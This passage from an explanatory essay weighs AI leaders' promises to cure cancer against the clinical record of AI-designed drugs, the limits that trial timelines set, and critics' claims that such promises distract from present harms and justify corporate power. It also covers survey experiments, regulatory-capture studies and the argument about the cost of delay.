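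### Where AI-designed drugs stand

The early record in drug development looks similar. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) reports how many of the molecules that completed each stage succeeded. In phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 out of 24 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, the first serious test of whether a drug works, 4 out of 10 succeeded, which is about normal. These numbers are tiny, but they are what you would expect if AI had become good at designing safe molecules but was no better than other methods at identifying which biological process to target.

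Rentosertib is one of the most promising candidates. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule, as a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Xu and colleagues gave 71 patients in China either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, and published the phase 2a results in Nature Medicine in June 2025. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were somewhat more common at the higher doses than on the placebo. The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. This rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20 on the placebo.

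This result is striking because patients with the disease normally get steadily worse. But the group that improved most had only 18 people, and 12 weeks is too short to learn whether they will live longer. Finding that out will require a bigger and longer trial.

Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, has got further. Takeda announced in December 2025 that the drug had succeeded in phase 3, the large trials that usually come before approval, and that the company planned to apply to regulators. The drug's discoverers relied heavily on software that combines physics simulations with machine learning, so whether AI designed it depends on how broadly you define AI. At the start of 2026, regulators had not approved any drug clearly designed by AI.

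### The ten-year timetable

Constantin reported that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, and others called the timetable in Amodei's share-sale video impossible. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, collected many more reactions in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (2026). He picked posts that agreed with him, but several came from people who like AI.

One was Eric Topol, a cardiologist who considers himself a superfan of Hassabis, according to The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*. Topol is very optimistic about AI in health but still called the goal impossible. Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, said it would be amazing but was "not likely". He described the map of biology as largely blank and called randomised testing in humans "the long pole in the tent", meaning the step that delays everything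 else. He expects steady, incremental progress.

Marcus also compares Amodei with Elizabeth Holmes, whom a jury convicted of defrauding investors in her blood-testing company, Theranos. The comparison is poor because Holmes misled people about what her machines could already do, while Amodei is forecasting cures that investors can see don't exist yet.

But the forecast leaves too little time to test and approve a typical new drug. One of the posts Marcus reproduces gives a median of ten years between the first human dose and approval for the 20 most recently approved drugs. At that pace, a drug that entered its first trial on the day of the video would be approved just after Amodei's deadline. Anthropic's founders say in their letter that the company's work can cut the writing of trial reports from months to minutes. This is useful, but patients still have to take the drug and researchers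 still have to observe its effects.

Amodei's earlier argument that a drug with a large effect could get through trials much faster has some merit. Imatinib, a leukaemia drug that worked for nearly every early patient on an adequate dose, went from its first human trial in 1998 to American approval in 2001. But that still took about three years, not the one year he suggested. Imatinib was also one of the most dramatic successes in cancer treatment, and it treated a rare cancer with an unusually simple genetic cause. To keep to the timetable, AI would soon have to produce drugs that work as well for most other cancers.

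How realistic the promised cures are also depends on what counts as a cure. The Argument, an online magazine, points out that a cure could mean ruling out any return of the disease, or just giving cancer survivors the same five-year survival rate as everyone else. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer drug company, told Amodei on X that the length of clinical trials alone makes a cure within a decade very hard to achieve. He thinks a more realistic aim is to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease that people live with, like HIV.

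## Do promised cures distract from present harms and justify corporate power?

A promise of cures can have effects long before anyone knows whether it will come true. The critics claim that such promises distract from present harms and justify corporate power. These claims need separate evidence because one effect could occur without the other. For example, the public could keep worrying about faulty software while investors and governments give its makers whatever they ask for.

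### Why present harms might look small

In the 2023 Truthdig conversation, Gebru said that while OpenAI's leaders wrote about a coming utopia, workers in Kenya were filtering ChatGPT's output. One worker said that after five months his mental state was so bad that he lost his entire family. Gebru thinks people who take a cosmic view can write off such harms as "blips on the way to utopia". Torres added that Bostrom had described even the worst disasters of the 20th century as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

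The threat of extinction can have the same effect. Gebru's example was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, who warns that it could wipe out humanity. According to her paraphrase, when CNN asked him about her concerns over language models, he called them minuscule compared to his. Someone who believes AI might kill everyone will rank that above biased software, but can still want the software fixed.

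Neither example involves medicine, but the argument may be even more persuasive when the promise is a cure. Knowing somebody who has cancer is enough to make you think that curing it matters more than a traumatised worker's conditions, whereas you have to accept some unusual philosophy to see his trauma as a minor setback on the way to a universe full of digital people.

### What the survey experiments found

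Hanna and Bender made the same complaint about extinction warnings in a 2023 article for Scientific American. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Participants read five news headlines with short lead texts about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

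The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, in both studies that used that scale. But ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms didn't fall. They rose by 0.18 points in the first study and by 0.12 in the third, where the rise could be chance.

One result favoured the critics. In the second study, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The larger third study found no such drop.

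The group that read about benefits comes closest to an audience for promised cures. Hoes and Gilardi chart its answers but report effect sizes only for the extinction headlines. We can't assume that headlines about benefits have the same effect, because a warning might make people warier of AI in general, while good news might make them less wary.

The ratings also leave out much of what worries the critics. A participant can rate every harm as serious, but a legislature has limited time for hearings and a foundation has limited money for grants. Reading five headlines once is also very different from following the news for years. Hoes worded her claim carefully when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far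 in treating her study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

The claim looks weak when applied to the general public, though. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction warnings have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

The claim is more plausible when applied to funders. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru complained that people with these beliefs had moved from the fringe to the forefront of AI funding and were "preventing me from doing my job". Checking whether she is right would take a study of where the grants went and what they would otherwise have paid for, since a survey of the public can't show this.

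### From a cure to a claim on power

The argument from promised cures to corporate power goes roughly like this. Curing cancer would be so good that it seems to justify almost any sacrifice. Only an enormous AI system can do it, and only a few companies can build one. Everyone else should therefore give those companies the money, electricity and data they need, and keep regulators from interfering.

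Hardly anyone says all of this at once. Altman moved directly from a cancer cure to building data centres in his post about 10 gigawatts, and Amodei suggested which company the public should trust with the job when he spoke of a "license to operate".

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because it takes priority over every other aim. Its main example is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate because, he said, people aren't organised to solve climate change anyway and AGI has the best chance of doing so. The institute adds, only as a hypothetical, that if AGI really is going to make the discoveries Amodei promises, someone might conclude that the government needn't fund science at all.

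The institute also explains how a wish for cures becomes an argument for favoring particular companies. If AI improves mainly by using more data and computing power, the companies that already control these have a huge advantage. Promising cures through ever larger models therefore amounts to promising that those companies will deliver them.

Gebru calls the result regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape the rules that ought to restrain them. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 the heads of several AI companies joined President Trump at the White House to sign voluntary safety standards. Two days later, Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) reported Gebru's view that the companies market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying to regulate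 themselves, so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. Voluntary standards suit companies that want to avoid binding ones. But Gebru was mainly criticizing exaggerated claims of danger, and she wasn't discussing cures.

She combined the two in a November interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI*. She hears a coded message from the companies that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if they don't. She linked this message to the coming share sales and to defence contracts, but also said the companies were using it as an excuse not to list. Anthropic listed two weeks later. Because her explanation fits both selling shares and not selling them, it is little help in predicting what the companies will do.

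The best attempt to measure these arguments suggests that cures play a small part in them. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, coded 100 news articles for signs of capture and for the reasons people gave to justify it. They chose 25 of the articles because those were about capture, so the other 75, all from Reuters, are a better guide to how common each argument is. Of these 75, 13% included the argument that regulation stifles innovation and 11% included complaints about red tape. "Potentially life-saving innovations" came up only as part of one of the rarer arguments.

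Birhane and colleagues don't claim to show what caused any policy, and their coding involved a lot of judgement. Pairs of coders chose exactly the same labels for only 21 of the 100 articles before they discussed their disagreements. The Reuters sample ends in March 2025, before most of the promises of cures, and private lobbying may never be reported in the news.

It is hard to find a law or a building permit that was clearly justified by promised cures. The closest example may be the launch of Stargate, a data-centre venture, at the White House in January 2025. Altman and Oracle's Larry Ellison both talked about curing cancer at the event, and Trump promised to use emergency declarations to help build the project. But Trump also talked about jobs and competition with China, and he might well have made the same promise if nobody had mentioned cancer.

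### Investors and the public

Investors have responded to the promises much more favorably than the public has. Anthropic's record share sale came nine days after the video in which Amodei made his boldest forecast, though investors also had revenue and fast-improving models to consider. In AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly.

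Some people have acted on their concerns about AI. The journalist Karen Hao told Democracy Now! that protests stalled more than $100 billion worth of data centres in 2025, and that the opposition came from across the political spectrum. If promising a cure were enough to win public consent, data centres should be easier to build. But the poll figures don't show that people disbelieve the promises, since someone could expect AI to cure cancer and still think it is moving too fast.

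Companies may not need the public's enthusiasm, at least for a while, because they can raise money from people who like the forecast and negotiate with governments that want economic growth. Local opposition matters more when companies need land and electricity.

### Why sincerity makes little difference

Whether Amodei fully believes his forecast or is merely a good salesman, he needs the capital, and the founders' company ends up with a majority of the votes on most shareholder matters.

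In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru called the TESCREAL outlook "a secular religion that aligns very well with large corporations". She argued that it lets billionaires see their wealth and intelligence as necessary to save humanity, instead of requiring them to give their money to people who need it now. The way they treat their own workers then becomes a minor concern. Billionaires could sincerely believe this, partly because it suits their interests.

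The ideology and marketing accounts complement each other. Gebru and Torres explain why someone would believe in the utopia, and Bender and Hanna explain who gains when others believe in it too. Investors probably strengthen the connection between ideology and marketing, because a founder who expects to cure cancer will tend to ask for more money than one who expects to make drug screening a bit cheaper, and will probably sound more convincing.

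Sincerity matters more for what happens after a discovery. If a company found an effective cancer drug, someone who mainly wanted to end cancer would try to make it cheap and widely available, even if that reduced profits. So far there is no such drug, so sincerity can't be tested this way.

### Altman and the "peasants"

Altman has made some of the sharpest criticisms of this bargain. The Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has 'not done a very good job'* (2026) reports that, in a podcast released on 23 August 2026, he admitted AI leaders had explained the technology's benefits badly and said some public scepticism was probably healthy. He also complained that some people in the field were offering to cure all disease and make things cheap if the public gave up its power "in the name of safety". The New World quotes his parody of the offer: "dear peasants, we will bequeath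 upon you these gifts of a cure for cancer". In the parody, the peasants would in return stop complaining and let the companies make all the decisions about the future.

The magazine thought Altman meant Amodei, and pointed out that Altman had also raised hopes of a cancer cure a year earlier. He also runs Anthropic's main rival. Still, his parody is very close to what Gebru has been saying, and her argument is harder to dismiss as an outsider's misunderstanding when the head of OpenAI makes it too.

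Altman's solution is very different from hers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reports that he called it "a completely unacceptable trade-off" for one lab to hold dangerous AI and share out the gains. He wants the technology to stay open to the public. But access to a chatbot doesn't by itself give people a say in how its maker behaves, and three or four very powerful companies would still be a problem for anyone worried about concentrated power.

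### The cost of delay

The strongest reply to the critics is that slowing AI down could kill people. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. Suppose that faster AI development had a one in ten chance of bringing forward, by a single year, treatments that would halve those deaths. The expected benefit would be:

10 million × ½ × ⅒ = 500,000 deaths prevented or postponed

Unlike the longtermist calculation, this one is about people alive now, and the probability isn't absurdly small. Andreessen's argument about sick children is a cruder version of the same calculation. Altman told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of the benefits. He meant harms such as hacks and scams, and he excluded a serious loss of control to AI.

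The builders can also say that nobody else would have paid for this. Anthropic raised roughly $107 billion in November, about twice what the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, spends in a year. The investors were hoping for a return, and few would have donated the money to cancer research instead.

This reply deserves to be taken seriously, but it assumes that delaying AI by a year would delay treatment by about a year. If testing drugs on patients is the slowest part of the process, the delay in treatment could be much shorter. The people building AI also don't treat speed as an overriding aim. In September 2026 Amodei asked the industry to slow the improvement of its models, and Altman backed him the same day, so they evidently accept that some dangers justify delay.

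Many present harms could also be reduced without delaying a cure. Paying Kenyan workers properly and looking after their mental health would cost OpenAI money, but it wouldn't hold up a cancer drug. An industry's need for capital doesn't show that it needs lenient rules. Drug companies spend billions on treatments that people urgently want, and they still have to show that these are safe. As Birhane and colleagues point out, governments tightened drug regulation after thalidomide, a badly tested medicine, caused thousands of birth defects and deaths.

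### Could smaller tools do the work?

The critics also answer that medicine doesn't need AGI, because well-scoped systems could do the same work. Gebru has long objected to the whole field pursuing ever larger models. Democracy Now!'s *2026 Right Livelihood Awards Announced in Stockholm* (2026) quotes her asking what is lost by "shutting out all other possible futures". She praised Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand company that builds tools for reviving languages on a small budget, in an interview with Satyanarayana (*Timnit Gebru*, 2026). It is a good example of useful AI built without a giant company, but reviving a language is very different from finding a drug.

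AlphaFold is better evidence for her side. DeepMind trained the 2020 version in a few weeks on computing power equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics processors, which is tiny compared with the 10 gigawatts Altman wanted. It also learned from a public archive of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. This suggests that good public data can matter more than an enormous data centre.

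AlphaFold is a difficult case for the critics, though. DeepMind's founders set out to build AGI, and Google spent heavily on the company for years before AlphaFold succeeded. A more modest organisation might have built the same tool, but none did so first. General-purpose models have also begun to produce useful results, including the molecular machine that Claude found and the tool that reduced errors in Nairobi clinics.

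Smaller tools can do some of the work of finding a drug, but nobody yet knows whether they can do all of it. The hardest part is often choosing which biological process to target. A general model that can combine evidence from many fields might be better at this than a tool built for one task, but this is unproven so far.

If large general models turn out to be necessary, private companies needn't be their only owners. Governments and charities paid for the Human Genome Project, which published its data freely while a private company raced to sequence the same genome. But the project cost about $3 billion, less than a thirtieth of what Anthropic raised in November.
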